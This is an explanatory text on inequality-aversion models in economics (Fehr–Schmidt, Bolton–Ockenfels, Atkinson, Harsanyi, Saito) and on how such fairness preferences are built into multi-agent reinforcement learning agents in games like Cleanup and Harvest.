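In a linear public goods game, each player decides how many of their tokens to put into a common pot. Each token in the pot returns m points to every player, where m is less than 1 but large enough that the group gains overall. Contributing a token lowers the contributor's payoff by 1 − m points and raises everyone else's by m, so it narrows the contributor's lead over each poorer player by one point. Inequality aversion adds at most β to the value of contributing a token, and it adds the full β only if the contributor is ahead of everyone else. Contributing can therefore raise a player's utility only if β is above 1 − m.

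Suppose four players have 10 tokens each and m = 0.5. If all contribute everything, each gets 20. If one player keeps all 10 tokens and the others still contribute everything, that player gets 25 and the others get 15. The player's utility is then 25 − 10β, which is less than the 20 from contributing if β is above 0.5.

If one of the four is selfish and keeps everything, a player who contributes along with the remaining two gets 15 and is 10 behind the free-rider, for a utility of 15 − 3.33α. If that player stops contributing, they get 20 and are 10 ahead of each of the two contributors, for a utility of 20 − 6.67β. Contributing is better only if β is above 0.75 + α/2. Since α is at least as large as β, β would have to be above 1.5, which the model rules out, so one selfish player is enough to stop everyone from contributing.

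The outcome can change if players can pay to deduct points from each other after seeing the contributions. Envy then helps cooperation, because an envious contributor will pay to reduce a free-rider's lead. In an experiment by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter, about 80% of players contributed everything in the last round when they could punish each other this way, while most of the same people contributed little or nothing without punishment.

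### The 1999 distribution

Fehr and Schmidt chose a distribution of parameters to match behaviour in ultimatum experiments, then checked whether it was consistent with behaviour in the other games. The offers in the table are out of 10 points, and proposers are assumed to know the distribution of α but not the α of the person they face.

| α | Share of people | Rejects offers below | β | Share of people | Best offer to make |
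|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0 | 0 | 30% | 3.33 |
| 0.5 | 30% | 2.5 | 0.25 | 30% | 4.44 |
| 1 | 30% | 3.33 | 0.6 | 40% | 5 |
| 4 | 10% | 4.44 | | | |

Even a completely selfish proposer with 10 to divide should offer a third of it. Ninety percent of responders accept this offer, so the proposer earns 6 on average. If the proposer offered 2.5, they would keep 7.5 when the offer was accepted, but only 60% of responders would accept it, so they would earn 4.5 on average.

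In the public goods game with four players and m = 0.5, cooperation requires all four to have a β above 0.5, which is true of only 2.6% of groups under this distribution. Across the experiments that Fehr and Schmidt reviewed, 73% of 1,042 subjects contributed nothing in the final round, so the prediction is roughly right but slightly underestimates cooperation. With punishment, the distribution implies that 61% of groups can sustain cooperation. This calculation also depends on which α goes with which β, and Fehr and Schmidt assumed that the most envious people also have the highest β.

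### Rival formulas

Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels developed a similar model at about the same time. In it, a player's utility is f(xᵢ, σᵢ), where xᵢ is the player's payoff and σᵢ is their share of the total payoff. Utility rises with xᵢ and, for a given xᵢ, is highest when the share is equal, at 1/n. The player compares their payoff with the group's average rather than with each other player's payoff.

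This changes whom an envious player would punish. In the group of four above, three contributors have 15 points each and a free-rider has 25. If one contributor could take 3 points away from another player, that contributor's share of the total would rise by the same amount whoever lost the points. A Bolton–Ockenfels contributor therefore doesn't care whether the free-rider or another contributor is punished, whereas a Fehr–Schmidt contributor would punish only the free-rider. In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, contributors mostly punished free-riders, which supports the idea that people compare themselves with individuals.

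Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin proposed that people care about the total payoff and about whoever is worst off:

Uᵢ = (1 − λ)xᵢ + λ[δ × min(x₁, …, xₙ) + (1 − δ) × (x₁ + … + xₙ)]

Here λ measures concern for the group, and δ divides that concern between the worst-off player and the total. Suppose someone can either give both players 400 points or take 375 and give the other player 750. Inequality-averse and selfish people both choose the equal split, while someone with enough concern for the total chooses the unequal one. Fehr and Charness report that half of the students who faced this choice chose the unequal split, giving up 25 points so that the other player could gain 350.

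This formula never gives another player's payoff a negative weight, so it can't explain why anyone rejects an offer in the ultimatum game. Charness and Rabin added terms for people who misbehave, which require three more parameters.

Social value orientation, a psychological measure, classes people as altruistic, cooperative or competitive according to how they divide money between themselves and another person. It amounts roughly to Uᵢ = xᵢ + w × xⱼ, where w is a single weight on the other's payoff. Rejecting an offer of 2 points out of 10 implies a w below −1/4, and making a sacrifice to help another implies a positive w. No single w fits a person who does both, such as someone with α = 1 and β = 0.6, who would split 10 points equally as a dictator and reject an offer of 2 as a responder. Fehr and Charness exclude this measure from their review of people's preferences because it can't detect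 inequality aversion.

### What later experiments found

*Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) combined 289 estimates from 40 articles. The average α was 0.467 (95% interval 0.302 to 0.642), and the average β was 0.331 (95% interval 0.266 to 0.396). An earlier version, *Meta-Analysis of Inequality Aversion Estimates*, found a similar average α of 0.426 from 85 estimates.

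A person with exactly these averages would reject offers below 2.4 out of 10 in the ultimatum game and keep everything in the dictator game. Real people give away about 20% on average in the dictator game, because some have a β much higher than the mean.

The estimates also contradict some of the original assumptions. About 40% of the estimates of α were zero or negative. Where a study estimated both parameters, α was larger than β only about 40% of the time, and the two had no detectable correlation.

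The estimates also vary with the type of experiment. Fehr and Charness, citing a version of the meta-analysis with 297 estimates, report an average α of 0.27 in dictator experiments and 0.73 in games where both players make choices. The average β is 0.39 in dictator experiments and 0.21 in those games. People may be more envious of an opponent than of a passive stranger, or the estimates may reflect anger at how the opponent behaved. Comparing these figures with others requires checking the signs, because Fehr and Charness define α as the weight on a richer person's payoff, so it is negative for an envious person.

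Inequality aversion is also less common among students. In the studies Fehr and Charness compiled that used one common test, 7 to 12% of students were inequality-averse, compared with 23 to 68% of people in broader population samples. Researchers who fit the same formula to language models therefore have no single human figure to compare the models with.

### Does one person's β carry over to another game?

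Most early tests compared different groups of people playing different games. In *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011) instead had the same people play four games, and analysed the 61 whose choices were consistent enough to give parameter values.

Researchers calculated each person's α from the lowest offer they would accept in an ultimatum game. To find β, they asked each person to choose either £20 for themselves and nothing for the other person, or £x each. Someone indifferent between the two has 20 − 20β = x, so β = 1 − x/20. A person who would accept £12 each, but no less, has a β of about 0.4.

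They then used these values to predict choices in a public goods game with m = 0.7, where nobody with a β below 0.3 should contribute. The number of people with a β that low (20) was close to the number who contributed nothing (17), but they were mostly different people. Thirteen of the 20 contributed, and most of the 17 had a β that allowed them to contribute.

Ultimatum offers showed a similar pattern. Everyone with a β above 0.5 should have offered half, but only 18 of 33 did. Of the 26 people with a lower β, 11 also offered half.

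The formula did better in a prisoner's dilemma where one player moved first. It predicted that, after the first player cooperated, the second would defect only if their β was below 0.3. Of the 20 second players with a β that low, 16 defected, compared with 22 of the other 41. β therefore helped predict individual choices, although almost twice as many people defected as the formula predicted.

Blanco and colleagues conclude that the formula captures different motives in different games, and that a person with one of these motives may lack the others. This makes it risky to estimate an agent's β in one game and treat it as a fixed trait. The formula could match the overall results of a second game while wrongly predicting what most individuals do.

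### The dispute over calibration

Avner Shaked began the dispute with a 2005 pamphlet and published a critique with Ken Binmore in 2009. Shaked argued that the ultimatum data don't determine Fehr and Schmidt's 1999 parameter distribution. For example, proposers who offer half could have any β above 0.5, but Fehr and Schmidt chose 0.6 for all of them.

This choice matters because m was 0.4 in the public goods experiment with punishment, so the players who keep cooperation going needed a β of at least 0.6. If Fehr and Schmidt had chosen 0.59, which fits the ultimatum data equally well, their explanation would have failed. Shaked also objected that Fehr and Schmidt had assumed the correlation between α and β, and that they called their test "crude" in 1999 but later described its predictions as quantitatively accurate.

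Binmore and Shaked added that Fehr and Schmidt "feel free to change the parameters of their model" to accommodate new data. In three later papers about employment and other contracts, the pair had replaced the 1999 distribution with one in which 60% of people were selfish and 40% had α = 2 and β = 0.6. The average α hardly changed, from 0.85 to 0.8, but the share of completely selfish people doubled.

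Fehr and Schmidt (2009), in *On Inequity Aversion*, replied that they had never claimed the ultimatum data pointed to a unique distribution. They said they had simplified the distribution because the contract games were very tedious to solve with four types, and that they had used the same simplified version in all three papers. They also said those papers used the formula to interpret results, not to test it. By then, Shaked had dropped an accusation about Fehr and Schmidt's conclusions on public goods games without punishment, and he and Binmore had withdrawn another about competitive markets.

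The reply reasonably explains the change of distribution, but it doesn't answer the objection about 0.6. The 1999 match with the punishment experiment is weak evidence for the formula because it depends on a value that the ultimatum data could not supply. The results that hold for any distribution are more persuasive. One is that competing proposers will offer the responder everything. Another, from the contract papers, is that a voluntary bonus paid after the work motivates people better than a generous wage paid in advance.

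### Intentions

All the formulas above, apart from the terms Charness and Rabin added for misbehaviour, depend only on who gets what. Fehr and Charness describe an experiment in which responders also reacted to whether the proposer had a choice. A proposer could offer a responder either 2 points out of 10 or an equal split. When proposers chose to offer 2, 44% of responders rejected it. In another version, the proposer had to offer 2, and 18% rejected it.

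The payoffs from accepting and rejecting are the same in both versions. Under the Fehr–Schmidt formula, a responder rejects an offer of 2 points if α is above 1/3, so 44% of people would need an α that high in one version and 18% in the other. Responders apparently disliked the inequality itself and also punished the proposer for choosing an unfair offer.

Fehr and Schmidt anticipated this problem and suggested that α and β could stand in for a concern about intentions, because people usually judge an intention by how unequal its result is. On this view, the parameters should stay the same across games in which people choose deliberately, but not when the choice is random. The formula can then still be used for many experiments, but the version with no alternative shows that deliberate offers can also differ in how much they reveal about intentions.

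Rabin had already proposed a formula that includes intentions explicitly:

Uᵢ = xᵢ + φ × k̃ⱼ × kᵢ

Here k̃ⱼ is how kind player i believes player j is being, kᵢ is how kind player i is in return, and φ is the weight on this exchange. Unkindness is negative, so answering unkindness with unkindness raises utility. This can explain why people punish a deliberate insult more than bad luck, but using the formula requires knowing what each player believes about the other. It also allows some strange equilibria, including one where a proposer offers 2 points knowing that the responder will reject them, because each player sees the other as hostile.

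## What happens when outcomes are both uncertain and unequal?

The same utility curve can describe both risk aversion and inequality aversion. Under logarithmic utility (power utility with ρ = 1), an even gamble between 4 and 16 has an expected utility of ½ ln 4 + ½ ln 16 = ln 8, so it is just as good as a certain 8. If 4 and 16 are instead the incomes of two people, and a planner scores their society by the average logarithm of income, the score is also ln 8. The planner therefore considers this society just as good as one where both people have 8.

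### Atkinson's index

Two papers in one 1970 issue of the *Journal of Economic Theory* established the connection between risk and inequality. Anthony Atkinson wrote about unequal incomes, and Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz wrote about risky prospects. Gajdos and Weymark explain in *Introduction to inequality and risk* (2012) that the two analyses have the same formal structure. Moving from 8 and 12 to 4 and 16 pushes the numbers apart without changing their average. Anyone whose utility curve flattens as amounts rise dislikes this change, whether the numbers are two people's incomes or the two prizes in a coin flip.

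Atkinson called the 8 in the example the equally distributed equivalent income. It corresponds to the certainty equivalent of a gamble. His inequality index is

I = 1 − (equally distributed equivalent) / (average income)

Here I = 1 − 8/10 = 0.2. The society could lose 20% of its total income and be just as well off if it shared the rest equally. The index depends on how sharply the curve bends.

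| ρ | Equal income that is just as good as 4 and 16 | Atkinson index |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 0.36 |

The index therefore measures inequality as judged by someone with a particular ρ. The better-known Gini index also depends on a judgement about inequality, but it weights incomes by rank. For two people with incomes of 4 and 16, the poorer person's income counts three times as much as the richer person's, so the equivalent income is (3 × 4 + 16)/4 = 7 and the index is 1 − 7/10 = 0.3. The same weighted sum can describe a gambler who gives extra weight to bad outcomes.

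### Choosing without knowing one's place

John Harsanyi's *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking* (1953) gave a reason to treat uncertainty and inequality as one problem, which he developed in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Suppose someone must choose between a society of two people with incomes of 4 and 16 and one where both have 9, without knowing which person they will be. If they have an equal chance of being either, the first society is an even gamble between 4 and 16. Someone with logarithmic utility values that gamble the same as a certain income of 8, so they would choose the equal society even if they cared only about their own income, and even though its total income is lower.

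In Harsanyi's later version, the observer also imagines having each person's preferences. If everyone involved follows expected utility theory, the observer ranks societies by average utility:

W = (U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ) / n

Mongin and Pivato (2018) review the objections in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*. The philosopher John Rawls denied that not knowing one's place in society justifies assigning equal probabilities, and would judge a society by its worst-off members. Prasanta Pattanaik pointed out that the observer must have some attitude to risk, which is a matter of taste. In the example, an observer with a ρ below 0.5 prefers incomes of 4 and 16, while one with a ρ above 0.5 prefers 9 each. Two impartial observers can therefore disagree about how much inequality is acceptable because one is more cautious.

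### Separating the two aversions

Outside Harsanyi's thought experiment, people usually know which payoff is theirs, and the two aversions come apart. Consider three ways to reward a pair of agents:

- Both get 5.
- A coin flip gives both 10 or both nothing.
- A coin flip gives 10 to one of them and nothing to the other.

An agent that is only risk-averse prefers the sure 5 and is indifferent between the two flips, because its own chances are the same in both. An agent that applies the Fehr–Schmidt formula to final payoffs, with no other utility curve, is indifferent between the sure 5 and the shared flip but dislikes the flip with one winner. Comparing the sure 5 with the shared flip therefore isolates risk aversion, and comparing the two flips isolates inequality aversion.

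In *Are People Inequality-Averse, or Just Risk-Averse?*, Carlsson, Daruvala and Johansson-Stenman (2005) measured people's risk aversion and inequality aversion through choices between lotteries and between imagined societies. The median ρ was between 2 and 3, which would make the gamble between 4 and 16 worth only about 5.5 to 6.4. Most subjects would also pay to live in a more equal society, so caution about their own income did not fully explain their choices. These payments were hypothetical, however, so choosing equality cost the subjects no real money.

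Risk aversion and inequality aversion were distinct but related in the experiment. Women and left-wing voters had more of both. Ferrer i Carbonell and Ramos (2019) cite the experiment as evidence that risk-averse people tend to be more inequality-averse. They add that researchers had tested this link only in the lab, not in samples of the general population. Rohde and Rohde (2015), in *Managing social risks*, also distinguish how much risk a society faces from how unequally that risk falls on different groups.

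### Before or after the coin lands

Suppose two agents flip a coin for a prize of 10 that they can't divide. Each expects 5, so applying the Fehr–Schmidt formula to expected payoffs finds no inequality and gives each agent a utility of 5. Applying it to final payoffs gives the winner 10 − 10β and the loser −10α, for an average of

½(10 − 10β) + ½(−10α) = 5 − 5(α + β)

With α = 1 and β = 0.6, each agent's expected utility from flipping a coin for the prize is −3, so the agents would rather destroy the prize than flip for it. Economists call fairness in expected payoffs *ex ante* fairness and fairness in final payoffs *ex post* fairness.

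An agent may act differently depending on whether it evaluates expected or final payoffs. Suppose an agent finds the prize and can either keep it, for a utility of 10 − 6 = 4, or offer to flip a coin for it. It offers the flip if it evaluates expected payoffs, because that gives a utility of 5, but keeps the prize if it evaluates final payoffs, even though it would have split a divisible prize equally.

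Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, used a similar coin flip to argue against Harsanyi. One option flips a coin to decide whether A or B gets 1 unit of utility, and the other always gives it to A. Total utility is 1 either way, so Harsanyi's formula ranks the options equally. Diamond preferred the coin flip because it gives B a "fair shake", and concluded that a social planner should not have to follow expected utility theory.

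Making the planner more averse to inequality doesn't solve the problem. As Mongin and Pivato show, an impartial planner considers "A has it" and "B has it" equally good. The coin flip always ends in one of these, so a planner who looks only at final distributions can't prefer the flip to choosing A or B outright.

Harsanyi replied that a "great lottery of life" has already decided who is A and who is B, so flipping a coin for the prize adds no fairness. His reply works only if a chance of having been someone else is as good as a chance of getting the prize. Simon Grant and colleagues reject that assumption. B also has a good reason to reject it, because B can still win the coin flip but can no longer turn out to be A.

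Looking only at expected payoffs also has a drawback, because it can hide unequal outcomes. In an example by Matthew Adler and Chris Sanchirico, one policy gives A a utility of 3 and B a utility of 1 for certain. Another uses a coin flip to decide which of them gets 4 and which gets 0. Under the second policy, each has an expected utility of 2, but the final gap between them is always 4, compared with 2 under the first. Adler and Sanchirico favour the first policy and advise policymakers to focus on "the prospects for equity, not the equity of prospects".

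A planner who values fairness in final outcomes can override what everybody wants. Suppose one coin flip decides which of A and B gets a utility of 9 and which gets 81, and another decides who gets 25 and who gets 64. Both prefer the first flip because it gives each of them an expected utility of 45, compared with 44.5 for the second. A planner who adds up the square roots of the final utilities scores the first flip at 3 + 9 = 12 and the second at 5 + 8 = 13, and so imposes the second on both.

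### Two impossibility results

In *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence*, Fudenberg and Levine (2012) ask whether an agent with a stake in the outcome can have both kinds of fairness. Their first result concerns independence, a basic assumption of expected utility theory. Under independence, an agent that likes outcome X at least as much as Y must also like a coin flip between X and Z at least as much as one between Y and Z.

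Suppose an agent would rather have 8 while its partner has 5 than have 7 each. Now suppose a coin flip gives the agent 1,000 and its partner nothing on heads, and the agent must choose what happens on tails. The agent might now choose 7 each, to make up for the chance that its partner gets nothing. This concern for fair chances violates independence. The finder who offers to flip for the prize violates it too, because under independence a coin flip between two outcomes can't be better than both.

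Any model that takes the expected value of a fixed utility over final payoffs does not account for whether people had a fair chance at those payoffs. Fudenberg and Levine apply this criticism to five well-known models, including those of Fehr and Schmidt, Bolton and Ockenfels, and Charness and Rabin.

Their second result concerns fair outcomes. They call an agent's preferences correlation-invariant if its choices between gambles on its own payoff don't depend on whether its partner wins at the same time. Suppose the partner gets a point on heads, and the agent prefers to win its own point on heads too, so that they win or lose together. If the partner's point moves to tails, a correlation-invariant agent must still prefer heads, which means it now prefers that exactly one of them wins. If heads and tails are interchangeable labels, this contradicts its original preference for winning or losing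 together.

If an agent cares about fair results, its attitude to its own risks therefore depends on what happens to its partner. A value of ρ measured when the agent gambles alone may not predict its choices when someone else's payoff depends on the same coin toss.

### Saito's mixed model

Saito (2013), in *Social Preferences under Risk*, combines the two evaluations. With U as the Fehr–Schmidt utility, the value of a gamble is

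V = δ × U(expected payoffs) + (1 − δ) × (expected value of U)

The weight δ runs from 0, where only results matter, to 1, where only chances matter. Fudenberg and Levine propose the same kind of mixture. Saito adds a set of assumptions about choices that, taken together, are equivalent to the mixture. One is that a gamble is at least as good as another if it is at least as good in both chances and results. Another keeps independence, but only when the outcome being mixed in gives everyone the same amount.

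For the coin flip, V = 5 − 5(1 − δ)(α + β). Saito's illustration is a man who finds one Super Bowl ticket and can go secretly or flip a coin with his brother. If α is larger than β, he flips only if

δ > (1 + α − β) / (α + β)

With α = 1 and β = 0.6, he flips the coin only if δ is above 0.875. If β is below ½, δ would have to be above 1, so he never flips. He will therefore consider flipping for an indivisible prize only if he would share a divisible one equally.

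Saito cites an experiment in which Philipp Kircher and colleagues asked 60 people to choose between keeping one euro, donating it to the Red Cross, and taking a 50-50 chance of either. A quarter chose to randomise. Their choice is consistent with a concern for fair chances, but it is weak evidence for the full formula because few people would envy the Red Cross for having more money than they do.

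δ can be measured more directly. Suppose an agent gets 10 for sure, while its partner gets 9 or 11 with equal probability. Each expects 10, but one always ends up ahead. If an agent with α = 1 and β = 0.6 considers this as good as 9.6 each, its δ is 0.5. The agent's own payoff never varies, so risk aversion about that payoff can't affect the answer.

The table gives the value of the coin flip for 10 under each approach, with the same α and β.

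| Fehr–Schmidt formula applied to | Value of the flip | What the modeller gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Final payoffs | −3 | Fair chances, correlation invariance |
| Expected payoffs | 5 | Fair results, independence |
| Both, with δ = 0.5 | 1 | Independence, correlation invariance |

None of these versions includes ordinary risk aversion. An even chance of 100 each or nothing for both is worth 50 in all of them. To model both aversions, a modeller must add a concave utility function and decide whether to apply it before or after the inequality penalties. Taking the square root of each payoff before comparing them turns 4 and 16 into 2 and 4, which shrinks the gap from 12 to 2. Taking the square root after subtracting the penalties fails for the loser of the coin flip, whose utility is −10, because negative numbers have no real square root. Exponential utility avoids this problem because it is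 defined for negative numbers.

### What a designer has to decide

A designer who writes the Fehr–Schmidt formula into a reward function has usually chosen fair results over fair chances, perhaps without noticing. Training increases the average reward, and each reward already includes a penalty for the inequality that occurred. To reward fair chances, the designer would have to average each agent's payoffs over many runs and then apply the penalty to those averages.

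An agent that cares about fair chances also needs a memory. Suppose the finder of the prize flips the coin and wins. If it evaluates expected payoffs afresh, keeping the prize is worth 4 and flipping again is worth 5, so it flips again, and does the same after every win. To stop, it must consider that its partner has already had a fair chance. An agent that satisfies independence doesn't have this problem, because it can ignore what would have happened if the coin had landed the other way.

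The designer must also decide whether to compare payoffs at each step or over a whole episode. Suppose two agents with α = 1 and β = 0.6 flip a coin 100 times, and the winner of each flip gets 10 points. Each agent wins 500 points on average, and their totals typically end up about 80 points apart.

| Payoffs compared | Average utility per agent |
|---|---|
| After each flip | −300 |
| Final totals after 100 flips | about 436 |
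| Expected totals | 500 |

Taking turns would guarantee both agents 500 points, but comparing payoffs at each step still gives a score of −300, because one agent gets 10 and the other gets nothing every time. Leaving every prize unclaimed scores 0, so agents trained on the step-by-step version could learn to waste indivisible prizes that they could have shared by alternating.

Comparing totals fixes this, but it ignores how long an agent has to wait. If A takes the first 50 prizes and B takes the last 50, there is no penalty, even though B had nothing for half the episode. If the episode ends after 60 prizes, A has 500 points and B has 100. The agents also need to observe the running totals, or they can't tell whose turn it is. Smoothed running totals are a compromise, and how quickly they fade determines how long an agent can be behind before it matters.

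The same decision arises for agents trained on the logarithm of their payoffs. A single step with no payoff scores minus infinity if the designer takes the logarithm at every step, but it may hardly matter if the designer takes the logarithm of the episode's total payoff.

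## How are fair or prosocial agents built, and do they cooperate?

Designers of multi-agent software traditionally assumed that each agent would maximise its own payoff. In *Fairness in multi-agent systems*, De Jong, Tuyls and Verbeeck (2008) argued that such agents would clash with the people they worked for, who care about fair shares, and proposed building human fairness into the agents. Their agents were simple learners that tried different demands and moved towards those that gave higher Fehr–Schmidt utility (α = 0.6, β = 0.3) rather than higher payoffs.

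In an ultimatum game over 100 points, the proposer learned to keep about 72 and offer 28, close to the lowest offer this responder would accept according to the formula (27.3). When the responder couldn't reject, the proposer kept everything, unless its β was 0.7, in which case it split the points equally. Learning was harder in a bargaining game where two agents each claimed a share and both got nothing if the claims added up to more than 100. With the original learning rule, they never maintained a valid agreement, because a slightly excessive claim cut the score to zero. De Jong and colleagues had to change the rule so that an agent with a score of zero would lower its claim.

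In these games, all players receive their rewards at the same time. In a longer game, one agent may work while another collects rewards, so the formula needs a way to measure who is ahead overall.

### Rewards that arrive at different times

Comparing rewards at each step penalises even agents that share fairly by taking turns. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, solved this by comparing running totals that fade over time:

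eⱼ(t) = γλ × eⱼ(t−1) + rⱼ(t)

Here rⱼ(t) is agent j's reward at step t, γ is the agent's discount on later rewards, and λ sets how much faster the total fades. If γλ = 0.98 and two agents take turns eating one apple per step, their totals settle at around 25 and stay half an apple apart. If one agent eats an apple every step and the other eats none, the gap grows to 50.

The agent then learns from a subjective reward, which is its actual reward minus the Fehr–Schmidt penalties on these totals:

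uᵢ(t) = rᵢ(t) − α/(n−1) × Σ max(eⱼ(t) − eᵢ(t), 0) − β/(n−1) × Σ max(eᵢ(t) − eⱼ(t), 0)

Every agent can see everyone's running total. The equation printed in the original paper has an index error in the last term, which subtracts eⱼ from itself, and the paper's supplement swaps the symbols, using α for guilt and β for envy.

The best values Hughes and colleagues found were α = 5 and β = 0.05. These can't be compared directly with the human averages of about 0.47 and 0.33, because the agents compare running totals of reward, which count the same apple again at every later step. With γλ = 0.98, an agent that eats an apple every step beside agents that eat none eventually loses 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 points per step to guilt, which is more than the apple is worth. A β of 0.05 can therefore act like a β above 1 in a one-shot game, a level Fehr and Schmidt considered implausible for people.

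### Cleanup and Harvest

Hughes and colleagues put five agents in each of two grid-world games, where each agent sees a 15-by-15 window around itself and gets 1 point per apple.

In Cleanup, apples grow in a field only while waste covers less than 40% of a separate river. Waste keeps appearing in the river, and the game starts just past that threshold, so no agent can eat until one of them cleans. Cleaning earns no reward, and an agent that is cleaning is too far from the field to eat.

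In Harvest, agents don't have to work to make apples grow, but they must limit how quickly they eat them. An apple regrows in an empty spot with a probability of 5% per step if there are at least three apples nearby, 2% if there are two, 0.5% if there is one and zero if there are none. Each agent gains by eating quickly, but if the whole group does so, the apples run out permanently.

In both games, an agent can also fire a beam that fines another agent. A hit takes 1 point from the agent that fired and 50 from the target, so the group must eat 51 apples to make up for a single fine.

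Selfish agents did badly in both games. In Cleanup, guilt solved the problem, but only when guilty agents made up a large part of the group. In groups of five guilty agents, two consistently cleaned large amounts of waste and the group ate well. Envy didn't help, because fining an agent for eating does not directly make cleaning more attractive.

The results were reversed in Harvest. Five guilty agents did only slightly better than selfish ones, but a single envious agent among five was enough to keep the field productive by fining agents that took too much. Strong enough envy makes fining very attractive. If another agent is 50 points ahead, one fine almost closes the gap, which raises the envious agent's subjective reward by more than 50 points when α = 5. The group ate far more apples as a result, but lost a huge number of points to fines.

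The supplement gives an argument for why guilt deters defection only when enough agents already cooperate. Suppose defecting yields d in the short run, cooperating yields c, and x out of n agents cooperate. A defector is ahead of the group average by (d − c) × x/n, so guilt with weight β lowers its payoff to d − β(d − c) × x/n. This is less than c only if x/n is above 1/β. With β = 2, more than half the group must already be cooperating, and with β below 1 no number of cooperators is enough. Running totals can raise the effective weight above 1, as in the example with γλ = 0.98.

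### Preference or early warning?

An agent that strips a patch of apples in Harvest loses reward much later, when nothing grows back. Learning algorithms are poor at connecting an action with such a delayed result. The inequality penalty arrives almost immediately, while the agent is pulling ahead of the others, so it might work mainly as an early warning of overharvesting.

Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalty to test whether its timing matters. Guilty agents in Cleanup then lost their advantage over selfish ones, and envious agents in Harvest no longer policed effectively. Part of the benefit therefore comes from when the penalty arrives, and a designer could perhaps get the same benefit from another well-timed signal unrelated to equality.

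Three simpler tests show that the preference also matters in itself. Two agents sat in separate rooms with apples, and one of them had a button. In the first test, the button sent that agent's own remaining apples to the other room. In the second, it gave the poorer agent extra apples without taking any from the richer one. In the third, it let the poorer agent remove the richer one's apples. Selfish agents left the buttons alone, guilty agents pressed the first two, and envious agents pressed the third. Pressing never earned the presser anything, even later, so the preference could not have been working as an early warning of a later gain.

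### Sharing rewards, taking logarithms, or both

The simplest prosocial agent adds a share w of other agents' rewards to its own. In the joint enterprise from the first section, if Susan's partner works hard, she values working hard at 7 + 7w and slacking at 8 + 5w, so she works hard if w is above ½.

Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, tested a version of this in Cleanup with five agents. Each agent added a multiple of the others' average running total to its own reward. The group collected 1,530 apples per episode, more than any other group they compared, but its poorest agent got nothing. The richest ate a third of the apples and did almost no cleaning, while the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. A sum of rewards is the same whoever eats the apples, so this objective does not discourage such a split.

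Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov Games*, replaced the sum with a sum of logarithms:

log Vᵢ + a × Σ log Vⱼ

Vᵢ is agent i's expected total reward, the sum covers the other agents, and a sets how much weight agent i gives them. Training divides each agent's gains by its expected total reward, so an extra apple counts ten times as much for an agent with an expected total of 2 apples as for one with 20. Because the logarithm applies to expected totals, agents that take turns earning more over many episodes count as equal even if their rewards in each episode are unequal.

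In a one-shot dilemma, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium if a is at least log(T/R) / log(R/S), where R is the payoff from mutual cooperation, T the payoff from defecting against a cooperator and S the payoff from cooperating with a defector. For Susan and Roberto, this threshold is log(8/7) / log(7/5), or about 0.40. All payoffs must be positive, and adding a constant to them changes the threshold. For example, adding 10 points to every payoff would raise Susan and Roberto's threshold to 0.46.

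Xu and colleagues trained seven agents in Cleanup. With a = 1, the group ate about 120 apples per episode and shared them fairly evenly. A group that maximised the plain sum ate about 40, and only two of its agents learned to harvest. Mohamed and colleagues got a high total from shared rewards, perhaps because they trained for 5 million steps and Xu and colleagues for only 300,000. The plain sum may be slow to learn from, because most of an agent's reward comes from what other agents do. The logarithmic agents also did worst at a = 1 and best at a = 0.7. Xu and colleagues tested only Cleanup and have no proof that their method converges. They acknowledge that apples in their version grew back too fast to be truly scarce.

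Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, combined altruism and fairness in one formula. With two agents it is

U = (w × own^k + (1 − w) × other^k)^(1/k)

where w is now the weight on the agent's own payoff. With w = ½, U is Atkinson's equally distributed equivalent of the two payoffs, with k = 1 − ρ. Any other w counts one payoff more than the other. Wei and colleagues write that an agent ignores inequality at k = 0, but this happens at k = 1, where the formula is a plain weighted sum.

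They applied it to the rewards each agent later collects, so an agent that has just cleaned gets credit for the apples it will soon eat. After searching over settings, they chose w = 0.3, so each agent gave more weight to its partner's rewards than to its own. They ran each method ten times on a hard version of Cleanup in which the cleaning beam failed half the time.

| Two agents in hard Cleanup | Runs in which both cleaned | Reward per step |
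|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0 of 10 | 0.12 |
| Average of both rewards | 0 of 10 | 0.18 |
| Inequality-averse | 2 of 10 | 0.14 |
| Altruism plus fairness | 9 of 10 | 0.31 |

The combined agents' lead was smaller when the beam always worked. Both agents cleaned in 6 of 10 runs, compared with 3 of 10 for inequality-averse agents. In Harvest, the combined agents earned 0.72 per step, selfish agents 0.49 and inequality-averse agents 0.43, but this comparison used a single random seed.

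Wei and colleagues also varied altruism and fairness separately. In Cleanup, more altruism increased total cleaning, while more fairness spread the work between the agents without increasing the total. In Harvest, altruism stopped the agents from stripping the field, but fairness made little difference because agents can strip a field while taking roughly equal shares. This limit applies to inequality aversion in general, since two agents are equal even when both get nothing.

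### Living with a free-rider

Hughes and colleagues admit that their guilty agents are "quite exploitable", and cite as evidence that cooperation needed a mostly guilty group. In the four-player public goods game from the earlier section, a contributor without envy has a utility of 15 when one player free-rides. With β = 0.8, its utility would drop to 14.7 if it stopped contributing too, because it would feel guilty about being ahead of the two remaining contributors, so it keeps contributing. The free-rider's lead doesn't lower its utility, so it wouldn't give up any of its own payoff to punish the free-rider either. Envy with α = 0.5 would protect it from exploitation by reducing its utility from contributing to 13.3, below the 14.7 it would get by stopping.

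Agents that use the other formulas can be easier to exploit, because they value a partner's gain even if the partner is already ahead. The table shows the conditions under which Susan works hard for each formula.

| Susan's utility | Works hard if Roberto does | Works hard even if he slacks |
|---|---|---|
| Fehr–Schmidt | β above 0.33 | never |
| Own payoff plus a share w of his | w above 0.5 | w above 0.5 |
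| Logarithms, with weight a on his | a above 0.40 | a above 0.63 |
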